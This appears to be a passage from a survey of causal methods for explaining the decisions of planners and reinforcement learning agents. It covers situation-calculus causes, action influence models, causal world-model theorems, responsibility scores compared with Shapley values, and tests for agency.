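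This limitation matters when the planner has missed a better plan. Adding a constraint cannot improve the best possible plan, but it can steer an imperfect search towards a better plan than it first found. For one difficult problem, the original plan took 256.171 units, and requiring a different action produced a plan 84.83 units shorter. The answer to "why A rather than B?" was that the planner had failed to find the better plan with B.

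A planner can also satisfy a constraint in a pointless way. When the user asks why Tom does not prepare shelf 4, in the new plan Tom prepares the shelf but never uses it. Krarup and colleagues therefore offer a stricter constraint that requires a causal chain from the suggested action to a goal. The plan under this constraint takes 29.003 units. In it, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again, which creates the required chain but has no purpose beyond satisfying the user's request.

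Krarup and colleagues tested how much the constraints slow down planning by randomly generating 840 restricted problems from three standard domains. The planner failed to solve 86 of them within the time limit, which was three minutes for all but one of the underlying problems. For each underlying problem, the median increase in planning time was less than four seconds. The planner failed most often when the question removed an action, in 30 of 120 cases. These failures are hard to interpret because the problem may be unsolvable without the action, or the planner may have needed more time. In a separate test, they added constraints one after another, and the planner still solved 20 of 30 problems with 12 constraints in place.

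Twenty volunteers then used the system to try to understand the warehouse plan. Both groups of ten received the new plans, but only one group saw the differences and costs highlighted. That group's median satisfaction was 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the other. Since both groups received the new plans, the study tested the highlighted comparison rather than replanning itself. It also didn't measure how well people understood the plan, only how satisfied they were. The reported significance test appears to treat each participant's several answers as independent, which would overstate the certainty of the result. Some participants still wanted the system to explain the logic behind its choice of action.

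### Causes in a recorded history

After a robot has acted, people often want to know which of its actions caused an outcome. Some researchers answer this question using the situation calculus, a logical language for describing actions and change. A situation is a history of actions, starting from the initial situation S₀, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. It adds the action to the history, with the action's ordinary preconditions and effects, unlike Pearl's do-operator, which replaces an equation in a causal model.

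In 2018 Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski used this language to define achievement causes, the actions in a history that brought about an effect that was false at the beginning and true at the end. The definition works backwards:

- Find the action that made the effect true for the last time, so that it stayed true until the end of the history. This is the primary cause.
- Work out what had to hold just before that action for it to be possible and to have the effect.
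- Treat that condition as a new effect and repeat, until the condition already holds in S₀.

Khan and Soutchanski (2019), in *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality*, illustrate this with a driverless car that has a collision avoidance system. If a hacker corrupts the system, the next turn damages the car. The car drives from intersection I to J and turns at J. The hacker then corrupts the system, the car drives to K, and it turns at K. To find out what caused the damage, we work backwards:

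| Condition to explain | Action that made it true | What had to hold before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Car damaged | Turn at K | Car at K; system corrupted or car already damaged |
| Car at K; system corrupted or car already damaged | Drive from J to K | Car at J; system corrupted or car already damaged |
| Car at J; system corrupted or car already damaged | Hack | Car at J |
| Car at J | Drive from I to J | Car at I, which was true from the start |

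The causes are the first drive, the hack, the second drive and the turn at K. The turn at J is not a cause because it contributed to none of these conditions.

If the hacker had corrupted the system twice in a row, only the first hack would be a cause, since the system was already corrupted by the time of the second. This is the natural answer to a case of preemption, but it doesn't come from a counterfactual test, because the second hack would have led to the same damage without the first. Liu and Belle designed their own definition to be counterfactual. It identifies an opening part of the history, which they prove always contains all the achievement causes, though it may contain other actions too. If a robot picks up and drops a fragile block C, then picks up block D, the goal "C is broken or the robot holds D" has two achievement causes, picking up C and dropping it. Liu and Belle's definition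 also includes picking up D, because that would have achieved the goal anyway.

Working backwards through preconditions can produce results as strange as those in the coke plan. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) describes a power plant whose cooling system fails, gets repaired and fails again. Under Shakil Khan and Yves Lespérance's 2021 version of the definition, the repair is an indirect cause of the system being out of order at the end, because the system had to be working to fail again. The first failure is also a cause, because it made the repair possible. Yet without the repair, the system would have stayed out of order after the first failure.

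The main aim of the 2026 work is to handle continuous change. In the example, the core starts at −50 degrees and heats by 35 degrees a second when a pipe has ruptured but the cooling system works. A rupture at the start would therefore bring it to 1,000 degrees after 30 seconds. No action need occur at that moment, so a search for an action that made the effect true then finds nothing. Khan and colleagues give two definitions of primary cause for such cases and prove them equivalent. One allows a modified but-for test, in which the analyst removes the cause together with any actions it preempted and checks that the outcome no longer follows. The definitions cover only primary causes, so they do not settle whether the repair should count.

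### When outcomes or starting conditions are uncertain

The original definition assumes that each action has one possible result. In *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025) consider a robot that moves through two risky locations, either of which may leave it vulnerable to interference. The robot ends up vulnerable, but the record does not show where this happened. An action is certainly a cause if it is a cause in every possible run that ends in the observed outcome, and possibly a cause if it is a cause in at least one of those runs. The move to the first risky location is certainly a cause, because it either made the robot vulnerable or put it where it could go on to the second location. The move to the second location is only possibly a cause, because the robot may already have been vulnerable.

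The number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain actions, so checking each run separately becomes impractical. Khan and colleagues instead give rules that reduce a question about the whole history to one about the history without its last action. Applying the rules repeatedly reduces it to a question about S₀.

An agent may also be unsure of the initial situation. In this framework, an agent knows a fact if it holds in every situation the agent considers possible. Suppose the driverless car considers it possible that its collision avoidance system was corrupted from the start. If it was, the turn at J would have damaged the car, and the later hack would be irrelevant. So the car knows everything that happened and that it is damaged, but not what caused the damage.

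### Actions that cause knowledge and intentions

Under Khan and Lespérance's 2021 definition, a message or sensor reading can cause an agent to know something by ruling out situations that the agent considered possible. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) adds intentions. Its example is a rescue drone that normally flies to its destination via location L₁. After take-off, a controller tells the drone that there is a thunderstorm at L₁ and asks it to visit another location, L₁′, which it does.

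The primary cause of the drone's visit to L₁′ is its flight there, but knowing this doesn't help the user. Khan therefore defines explanation more broadly than causation. An action explains an outcome if it caused the outcome, or if it caused the intention behind another action that explains the outcome. The controller's request caused the drone to intend to visit L₁′, and the drone flew there because of that intention, so the request explains the visit. The same reasoning applies to the controller, whose request might come from an earlier commitment to safety.

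This explanation relies on knowing the intention behind the flight. Khan leaves recognizing that intention to a separate program, which the theory treats as a black box. The model also assumes that the drones always adopt the controller's requests as intentions. Rostamigiv and Khan (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, add that the framework requires deterministic, fully observable actions in a known order.

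They describe the question as why the drone visited L₁′ rather than taking its usual path through L₁. By their analysis, the request is the only cause of the intention to visit L₁′, so the storm warning is not part of the explanation. But the warning ruled out the usual route, because a drone in this model cannot fly to a place where it knows there is a storm. Their definition explains the drone's route without considering the foil, and someone who asked the contrastive question would probably want to hear about the storm.

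## Models of what an agent's actions bring about

A planner's list of preconditions and effects lets a program work out what each step of a plan is for. A model-free reinforcement learning agent has no such list, so researchers who want to explain an action by what it achieves have to model its effects. Madumal and colleagues did this for an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, in which players build bases and armies and try to destroy their opponent's.

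### Action influence models

An action influence model is a structural causal model (SCM) in which each arrow is labeled with an action and applies only when the agent takes that action. A variable can therefore have several equations, one for each action or set of actions that affects it. Variables with no outgoing arrows represent rewards.

The StarCraft II model has four actions and nine state variables. The example below uses the numbers of workers (W), supply depots (S), barracks (B), the agent's own army units (N), destroyed units (D_u) and destroyed buildings (D_b). The agent trains marines (soldiers) in barracks, and the number of supply depots limits how many marines it can have. The arrows from S and B to N are therefore labelled "train marine", and the equation for N under that action takes S and B as inputs. The equation for S under "build supply depot" takes only W.

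Madumal and colleagues draw the graph by hand and fit the equations while the agent trains. The program stores each step of play as a record (s, a, r, s′) of the state, action, reward and next state. It draws records at random and uses regression to improve the equations for the action in each record. A record in which the agent built a depot, for example, improves only the equation that predicts S from W.

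To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards, which gives S → N → D_u and D_b. If a chain is long, the program keeps only the first variable, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards.

To answer "why did you not build barracks?", the program also traces the chain for barracks, B → N → D_u and D_b, and looks for a difference between the two chains, as Miller's account of contrastive explanation requires. In the published example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and has destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings. The program compares this state with an imagined one in which building barracks would be the right choice. The only difference is that the agent has 3 depots in the imagined state. The program answers that building a depot is more desirable, in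 order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

This answer leaves out the most informative part of the comparison, that the agent has 1 depot rather than 3. It is also unclear where the 3 comes from. Under the formal definition, the program calculates the imagined state by running the equations forward from the alternative action, but in this example the chain for barracks does not include the number of depots.

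### Testing the explanations on people

Madumal and colleagues first checked whether their models could predict what trained agents would do next. For each action, the equations predict how the state would change, and the program picks the action with the largest predicted change, on the assumption that a good agent will do whatever has the most impact. The program was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only about 57% of the time in BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot. BipedalWalker has continuous actions, which the model cannot represent accurately.

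They then recruited 120 people and divided them evenly into four groups. Participants watched five short clips of the StarCraft II agent and could ask why it did or did not take an action. One group saw answers from the action influence model, and another saw answers from a version with more detailed actions. A third group learned only which relevant variables an action was likely to increase, and the fourth got no explanations. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong prediction scored 0.

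| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Action influence model | 10.90 |
| Action influence model with detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The group without explanations scored barely above 8, the score for answering "I don't know" every time. The action influence group scored significantly higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variables group (p = 0.034). These p-values come from the paper's table of comparisons, and its text swaps them. The detailed version was not significantly better than either alternative.

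When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", the mean scores hardly changed, so only a few people can have chosen that answer. With this scoring, the action influence group predicted about 5.5 of the 8 actions correctly on average, compared with 4.2 for the group without explanations.

Participants rated the action influence explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variables explanations, but not as significantly easier to understand. The explanations had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that participants may need more interaction with the agent to develop trust, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player.

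In the study, these explanations helped people predict this agent, perhaps by teaching them how the game works. Someone who knows that depots allow a larger army can guess what a sensible player would do, and the guess will often be right if the agent plays sensibly.

### Explaining an action by a later one

The same researchers acknowledged this problem in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They say that because the equations model the environment, the explanations show why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. To account for those choices, they trained a small decision tree to imitate the agent's policy from recorded states and actions.

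They also collected 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour that 30 people wrote in their own words. These often mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible, such as building barracks in order to train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. The new system uses a second neural network to predict B, the "distal" action. One of its explanations might be that the agent trains marines because it has fewer than 18 units, and that this enables an attack, which serves the goal of destroying the enemy.

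The decision tree predicted the agents' actions better than the action influence model did in all six test environments:

| Environment | Action influence model, best of three regression methods | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |

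In a study with 90 people, distal explanations led to more correct answers than no explanations in three StarCraft II scenarios. They clearly outperformed the older causal explanations in only one, where participants had to help the agent build something (81% correct against 50%). In the other two, the scores were 60% against 50% and 80% against 71%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In the building scenario, participants had to say what they themselves should do next, so the result shows that distal explanations help people work with an agent, which is not quite the same as helping them understand its decisions.

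The system leaves out of its explanation any variable in the tree that is not on the causal chain from the action to the reward, on the grounds that such variables are causally irrelevant. But a variable can be irrelevant to an action's effects and still determine the agent's choice. Agent A in the grass-and-sand maze chose which way to turn based on the floor, which does not affect whether a turn leads to the pill. Even if the tree included the floor, the system would remove it from the explanation, and with it the evidence that the agent had learned the wrong rule.

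### Learning the graph from data

Drawing the graph by hand works only when someone already understands the environment. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) learns the graph from data instead. Arrows run only from the current state and action to the next state, so their direction follows from the order of events. The program draws an arrow from one variable to another if the two are still statistically dependent given all the other inputs. A neural network then estimates how much each arrow matters under each action. To explain an action, the program uses the agent's policy to simulate the next few steps and highlights the paths that lead to a reward.

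Yu and colleagues tested this on Build-Marine, a small StarCraft II game in which the agent earns a point for each marine. The learned graph explained why the agent builds supply depots: they are necessary for barracks and allow it to have more marines. But the graph had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although human players know that more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues think this is because the agent had not tried building more workers often enough during training to reveal the connection. A graph learned from an agent's experience can therefore miss the effects of actions that the agent neglects, and "why not?" questions are likely to be about those actions.

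In this game, Yu and colleagues also used the model to generate simulated experience for training the agent. They argue that using the same model for training and explanation makes the explanations more faithful. This is plausible, because even the model's mistakes may then help to explain the policy. For example, if workers bring in no money in the simulated games, the agent will not learn from those games to build them. However, the policy is a separate network that chooses actions without using the model.

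Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object that labelling arrows with actions is unhelpful in games where a player controls many units at once. An arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base, for example, adds little to what people can see by watching. The variables in their graphs are mostly counts of different types of unit. The program estimates how each count affects the change in every other count, adjusting for the remaining variables, and draws an arrow if almost all of its estimates of that effect have the same sign.

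These estimates are causal only if the recorded variables include every confounder. Zhang and colleagues assume that they do, but unit counts don't include the units' locations. If an enemy army near the base causes a player to produce some units and lose others, the graph may wrongly show one count affecting the other.

Eight experienced players used the system to predict what would happen next in MicroRTS, a simple strategy game. They gave eight correct answers out of eight with its graphs and four out of eight without them. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory because the sample is small. They also say their graphs are meant to match the policy's behaviour and do not recover the agent's internal reasoning.

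Other researchers have extended causal explanation to several agents acting together, or reduced a complicated system to a smaller SCM that responds to interventions in the same way. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) lists examples of both.

### Giving the agent instructions

*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) describes a program that learns about an agent by telling it what to do, rather than relying on what it happened to do. The program puts the agent in a chosen starting state in a simulator and gives it a list of actions to attempt. It then records how many steps the agent completed and what state the agent reached. It uses the answers to many such queries to work out each action's preconditions and effects, in terms that the user has supplied.

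If a delivery robot has only handled blue crates, a program that learns from its logs might infer that the robot can deliver a crate only if it is blue. Verma and Srivastava's method can test this by putting a red crate in the starting state and telling the robot to deliver it. A program that learns from logs can also miss a real condition. If every recorded truck journey was within one city, the program cannot tell from the logs whether trucks can drive between cities.

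Each query sets the starting state, which reveals an action's preconditions, and the action, which reveals its effects. Verma and Srivastava prove that the resulting model contains exactly the causal relationships in the agent's true model. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and fully observable and does not change over time.

The program needed 17 queries for a simple domain with three actions and 535 for one based on the card game FreeCell. Verma and Srivastava compared it with FAMA, a program that learns from recorded sequences of actions. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as it received more data. They gave FAMA random three-step sequences, so the quality of the data may explain part of the difference.

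Two queries per action are enough if the agent can report which precondition failed, but this requires the agent to know the preconditions of its own actions. The simpler kind of query only requires the agent to attempt an action.

The learned model shows what the agent can do and what happens when it acts, but not what the agent would choose, because the instructions replace the agent's own choices.

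### Good reasons for a bad agent

The main objection to explaining actions by their effects is that the explanation largely leaves out the agent's policy. In an action influence model, the answer to "why A?" depends on the action, the current state, the graph and the equations. The policy affects the answer only by helping to produce the data used to fit the equations.

Suppose a steering fault makes the parcel robot turn left at every junction. An action influence model of the office would link the left turn to a charged battery, and a charged battery to a delivery. If asked why the robot turned left, the program would answer that it did so to charge its battery and deliver the parcel. It would give the same answer for a robot that turns left only when its battery is low. If asked why the faulty robot didn't turn right when its battery was full, the program would answer that turning left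 was more desirable, even though turning right would have been better. The template for "why not?" questions includes the words "more desirable", and the definitions include no check that they are true.

A more accurate model of the environment does not solve this problem. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an SCM whose predictions of the next state correlated at 0.9997 with the true values in CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. Such a model can reliably predict what would happen if the agent acted differently, but it would do this equally well for an agent that acted at random.

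A better defence appeals to how the agent learned. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that have led to reward, so the fact that the dock charges the battery may be part of why a trained robot goes there. One could test this causal claim about training by disconnecting the charger, training a new robot and seeing whether it still learns to turn left. But some choices result from faults, or from features that merely accompanied success in training, and an action influence model does not distinguish these from choices that the agent learned because of their effects.

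### What capable agents must have learned

There is also the theoretical reply that a sufficiently capable agent must itself have learned how its environment works, so a model of the environment would also describe something in the agent. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind support this under different assumptions.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision, knowing how someone has intervened on the variables in its environment. If the agent decides optimally after every such intervention, including random mixtures of interventions, its decisions are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its success.

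The proof looks for the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose that an agent with nothing to observe chooses between two options. After one change to the environment, the first option is better by an amount Δ₁. After another, the second is better by Δ₂. If the first change happens with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, the agent will switch options when

p Δ₁ = (1 − p) Δ₂

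If the switch occurs at p = 0.25, Δ₁ is three times as large as Δ₂. Such comparisons over many mixtures determine the probabilities in the causal model.

The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may lack some weak causal links. More seriously, the theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the parts of the environment on which success depends. This excludes MDPs, and therefore the robots and game-playing agents discussed so far. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

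Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow actions to change the environment. Instead of robustness to change, they require the ability to pursue many goals. The agent receives a goal as an input, and a goal can consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence. For every such goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The environment must be finite and fully observed, its probabilities must not change, and every state must be reachable from every other. If so, one can calculate each transition probability P from the policy alone, with an error of at most

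√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The parcel robot's ramp breaks one of these conditions, because a robot that stops there never leaves. Suppose instead that a technician always rescues it. We can give the robot a choice between two goals for its next 100 climbs on a low battery, that at most k succeed or that more than k do. Its first action commits it to one goal. Since a climb succeeds with probability 0.6, an optimal robot will choose "more than k" for every k up to 59 and "at most k" from 60 onwards. We can estimate the probability from the k at which its choice switches, without watching any climbs. For an imperfect agent with δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error in this estimate to about 0.23 when n = 11 and 0.07 when n = 101.

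Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

The theorem does not cover agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. The theorem also does not apply to the StarCraft II agent of Madumal and colleagues, which has one fixed objective and cannot be given others. Where the theorem applies, it establishes that the policy encodes a model of the world, but not that the agent uses this model to plan or to choose a particular action.

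The results nevertheless suggest that explanations would be better if they used a model extracted from the agent's policy instead of one fitted to the environment. If the agent is close to optimal under its own model, the method of Richens and colleagues recovers that model, including its errors. We could then explain that the robot avoids the ramp because the model inferred from its choices gives a success rate of 0.3, although the true rate is 0.6. This would reveal that the agent is badly trained instead of crediting it with good reasons. The approach would not work for the robot with the steering fault, because its choices do not follow from any model.

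*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the assumptions further. In fully observed environments, the agent need only do well on average over a set of test goals, and it may choose its actions partly at random. When the agent cannot see the whole state, doing well on suitable tests still requires a memory that distinguishes histories with different likely futures.

Predicting the effects of interventions is still not enough to answer "why not?" questions, which are about counterfactuals. Nayebi proves that even exact transition probabilities do not generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose that the robot can choose between two ramps and climbs each successfully 60% of the time. Rain might make both ramps slippery on the same days, or each ramp might have its own unrelated problems. The transition probabilities are the same in either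 case, so if the robot gets stuck on one ramp, we cannot work out from them whether it would have got up the other.

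## Models of how a decision was reached

In an action influence model, the robot with the steering fault appears to have good reasons for turning left, because the model describes the office and not how the robot chooses its turns. If the agent is a planner, the procedure it uses to choose actions can be the causal model, since a planner computes its policy from explicit numbers by known equations. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that solve an MDP.

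These methods intervene on quantities in the agent's calculation, so their results are claims about that calculation, whether or not its figures accurately describe the world.

### Choosing what may vary

Nashed and colleagues use one SCM for the features of the current state and another for the calculation of the policy. In the feature model, features such as location and battery level determine the state s. The state determines the action through true/false variables π_sa, each true if the policy chooses action a in state s. The policy stays fixed, so this model can represent a bad policy as easily as a good one.

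In the calculation model, the variables are the transition probabilities, the rewards, the values V(s) and, again, the π_sa. The equations are the Bellman equation and the rule that the policy chooses the action with the highest value. The current state stays fixed, and changing a reward or a probability changes the values and may change the action.

Any variable that the analyst moves into the background can no longer be a cause, so this choice determines what kind of explanation comes out. On a low battery, the parcel robot values a left turn at 9 and a right turn at 6:

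| What may vary | Change that would make the robot turn right | Resulting explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The battery is high | The battery was low |
| Transition probabilities | The ramp succeeds more than 90% of the time | The ramp often fails on a low battery |
| Rewards, one for each route | A delivery by the ramp earns more than 15 | The ramp brings no extra reward |
| Values of future states | The dock is worth less than 6.67 | The dock is a good place to be |

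Which causes an analyst finds also depends on how they divide a quantity into variables. If a single variable sets the reward for a delivery by either route, changing it scales the value of both options in proportion. No positive reward then makes the robot turn right, so the reward does not count as a cause of its decision. Nashed and colleagues also keep the discount factor in the background, because they think people are unlikely to want it as a cause. However, this robot would take the ramp if its discount factor were below 0.6, so "because its discount factor is high enough" is a correct explanation that their setup excludes.

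### The MeanRESP algorithm

Nashed and colleagues use the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition to find causes. They call X = x a weak cause of an action if it meets conditions AC1 and AC2, and an actual cause if it also meets AC3. AC2 requires a contingency W = w under which (a) some other value of X makes the agent choose a different action, and (b) the actual value of X keeps the action the same, even if only part of the contingency is in place.

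The algorithm MeanRESP finds weak causes and gives each a score based on Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, averaged over contingencies. For the feature model it works as follows:

1. Choose a set of features X, and start with contingencies of size β = 0.
2. Go through every set W of β other features and every combination of values w for them. Let t be the number of these contingencies.
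3. Apply each contingency, and every part of it, to the actual state without changing X. If the action changes, discard the contingency, because it fails AC2(b).
4. If the contingency survives, try every alternative value of X as well. Each one that changes the action satisfies AC2(a) and adds 1/|D(X)| to a total σ, where |D(X)| is the number of values X can take.
5. Calculate ρ = σ / (t(1 + β)). If ρ is above zero, X is a weak cause with that score. Otherwise, increase β by one and return to step 2, until no other features remain.

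Suppose a robot turns left if its battery is low, or if the ramp is icy and the parcel is heavy, and all three are true. With β = 0, charging the battery changes nothing, because the ice and the weight are enough for a left turn. With β = 1, there are four contingencies: the ramp is icy, the ramp is clear, the parcel is heavy, or the parcel is light. All four pass step 3 because the low battery keeps the robot turning left. With a charged battery, the robot turns right if the ramp is clear or the parcel is light. Each of these two contingencies adds 1/2 to σ, so σ = 1 and the low battery's score is 1/(4 × 2) = 1/8.

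Only one of the four contingencies, the one with a charged battery, makes the turn depend on the icy ramp, so the ice scores 1/16. The weight also scores 1/16. Under Chockler and Halpern's original measure, all three features would have responsibility 1/2, because each needs one other change. MeanRESP ranks the battery first because more contingencies make the turn depend on it. Every combination of two or three features is also a weak cause, and all three together score 3/8. None of these combinations is an actual cause, because each contains a smaller weak cause.

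If the parcel is light, the low battery scores 1/2 and the other features score 0. Under the 2001 version of the definition, the ice would still count as a cause, because the turn would depend on it if the battery were charged and the parcel were heavy. The 2005 version excludes this contingency, because charging the battery alone would make the robot turn right. MeanRESP can use either version.

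For the robot with the steering fault, every score is zero because no change to the features alters its turn. This result is correct, and an action influence model cannot give it.

The algorithm above follows the published pseudocode, which stops at the smallest contingency that works. Nashed and colleagues also describe a variant that counts contingencies of every size. In their demonstration, which uses a robot in a grid with four goals, the time left before a breakdown can take six values and scores 0.85. The algorithm above could give it at most 5/6, or about 0.83, so the published scores probably come from the variant.

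In that grid, the robot turns left at a junction. When a repair gives a reward of −1, the rewards for goals 1 and 3 are both causes of the turn. When a repair gives a reward of 2, only the reward for goal 3 is a cause, because the robot can collect the repair reward repeatedly and would never go to goal 1. The absence of goal 1's reward from the causes suggests that the rewards are badly set, but a person has to notice it.

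### Exactness, cost and sampling

The feature model is exact for any MDP with discrete states. Nashed and colleagues prove that the calculation model is exact when the agent plans over a fixed number of steps. Their proof makes a separate copy of each state for each step, so that influence runs only from later states back to the present decision. The analyst must also restrict rewards and probabilities to a finite list of possible values.

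If the number of steps is not fixed, two states that lead to each other have values that depend on each other, so the causal graph contains loops. The software then stops the calculation at a chosen horizon and deletes the influences that run the wrong way, which makes the result approximate. To explain an action by future states, it searches those states and ranks them by how much they contribute to the value of the current one. This ranking is a heuristic and does not apply the definition of a cause.

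Exact analysis quickly requires too much computation. With eight features of 20 values each, there are 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, contingencies for each feature. Nashed and colleagues therefore also sample contingencies at random. Sampling can miss a real cause but cannot produce a false one, because a score rises only when a sample meets the definition. They prove that the probability of missing a cause with score ρ after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. After 50 samples, this bound is about 0.001 for a score of 1/8 and 0.04 for a score of 1/16. In tests on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game with eight features, sampling remained fast as the number of features grew, while the exact method's running time rose steeply.

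### Comparison with Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, are a common measure of how much each input contributed to a model's output. Suppose we fix the robot's features at their actual values one at a time, while those not yet fixed vary at random. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when we fix it, over all possible orders. For the three-feature robot in the table, the output is 1 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn, and we treat all combinations of features as equally likely.

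| Feature | MeanRESP, heavy parcel | Shapley, heavy parcel | MeanRESP, light parcel | Shapley, light parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low battery | 1/8 | 5/24 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| Icy ramp | 1/16 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/24 |
| Parcel's weight | 1/16 | 1/12 | 0 | −1/12 |

When the parcel is heavy, both methods rank the features in the same order. When it is light, the Shapley value of its weight is negative, because a light parcel makes a left turn less likely. A responsibility score cannot show this, because it is zero for any feature that did not help cause the action.

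Nashed and colleagues show that the responsibility score is a weighted form of the Shapley value. It gives less weight to contingencies that change more features, and no weight to those that change the action by themselves. A single feature's Shapley value can be lower than its responsibility score, as in the light parcel example. Nashed and colleagues state that this never happens, but their proof overlooks negative contributions.

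The comparison used 60 states from each of four environments: Lunar Lander, a taxi task, blackjack and highway driving. The methods' lists of top-ranked features differed by roughly 10–20% on average. In some cases, the two versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition agreed less with each other than with Shapley values. An explanation that names only the top few features can therefore depend on the choice of method. The results do not show which method is better, because there was no correct answer to compare against.

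### What people preferred

Nashed and colleagues ran two user studies, one of which first appeared in an earlier version of this work, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022). In that study, 189 people watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations by how well they felt each would help someone understand the car. Four explanations came from the new framework, one for each kind of variable, and three came from older heuristic methods that used features, rewards or transition probabilities. All seven had the form "The car did this because …".

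The ranking, from best to worst, was:

1. the framework's explanations by features and by future states, which tied;
2. the heuristic explanation by features;
3. the framework's explanations by rewards and by transition probabilities, which tied;
4. the heuristic explanation by rewards;
5. the heuristic explanation by transition probabilities.

Nashed and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for this ordering, with a significance threshold of 0.0024 to account for 21 comparisons. For each kind of information that both approaches used, participants preferred the causal version. But they preferred the heuristic explanation based on features to the causal ones based on rewards or transition probabilities, so the kind of information may have mattered more than the method that selected it. The heuristic search also produced one of the two top-ranked explanations, the one based on future states.

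The length of the explanations may also have affected the rankings. In one example, the heuristic method's only explanation for a move to the right lane was that the car was in the left lane. The causal method's explanation added that a collision in the left lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. The significance test treats rankings as independent, although each participant ranked all seven explanations three times. Participants were asked which explanations they thought would be helpful, but the study did not test whether they understood the car better.

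In the second study, 199 people imagined being either a passenger with no control over the car or a driver who could take over. Each watched eight clips, each with one explanation from the framework, and rated on a five-point scale how the explanation affected their trust and understanding and whether it was necessary. Drivers and passengers differed significantly only in how they rated explanations by future states (p = 0.005, against a threshold of 0.0125); for rewards, p was 0.06. Ratings of trust and understanding had a correlation of 0.68.

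The most common response was "somewhat agree", which Nashed and colleagues take as a sign that the explanations improved trust and understanding. The study had no comparison group that saw no explanations, so this is only the participants' own impression. When asked whether they would take over after each explanation, drivers were least inclined to do so after explanations by features and, it seems, most inclined after explanations by rewards.

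### When a cause is also a reason

The battery level causes the robot's turn even if the robot follows a fixed rule that serves no purpose. The claim that the robot turned left in order to reach the dock is stronger. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose testing such claims by asking whether the system would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any valve, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so they conclude that it is not an agent.

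Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenter changes this so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn about the change, a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left.

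Kenton and colleagues represent such changes by adding a variable to the SCM for each rule in the situation, such as how slippery the ice is, where the cheese tends to be and how the mouse decides. An arrow from the cheese rule to the decision rule means that the mouse adapts its decisions when the cheese tends to be somewhere else. If the experimenter also makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, which shows that its position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese.

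The test is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects, and the result depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so it fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most reinforcement learning agents. The training process passes, but the policy is frozen once training ends and generally fails.

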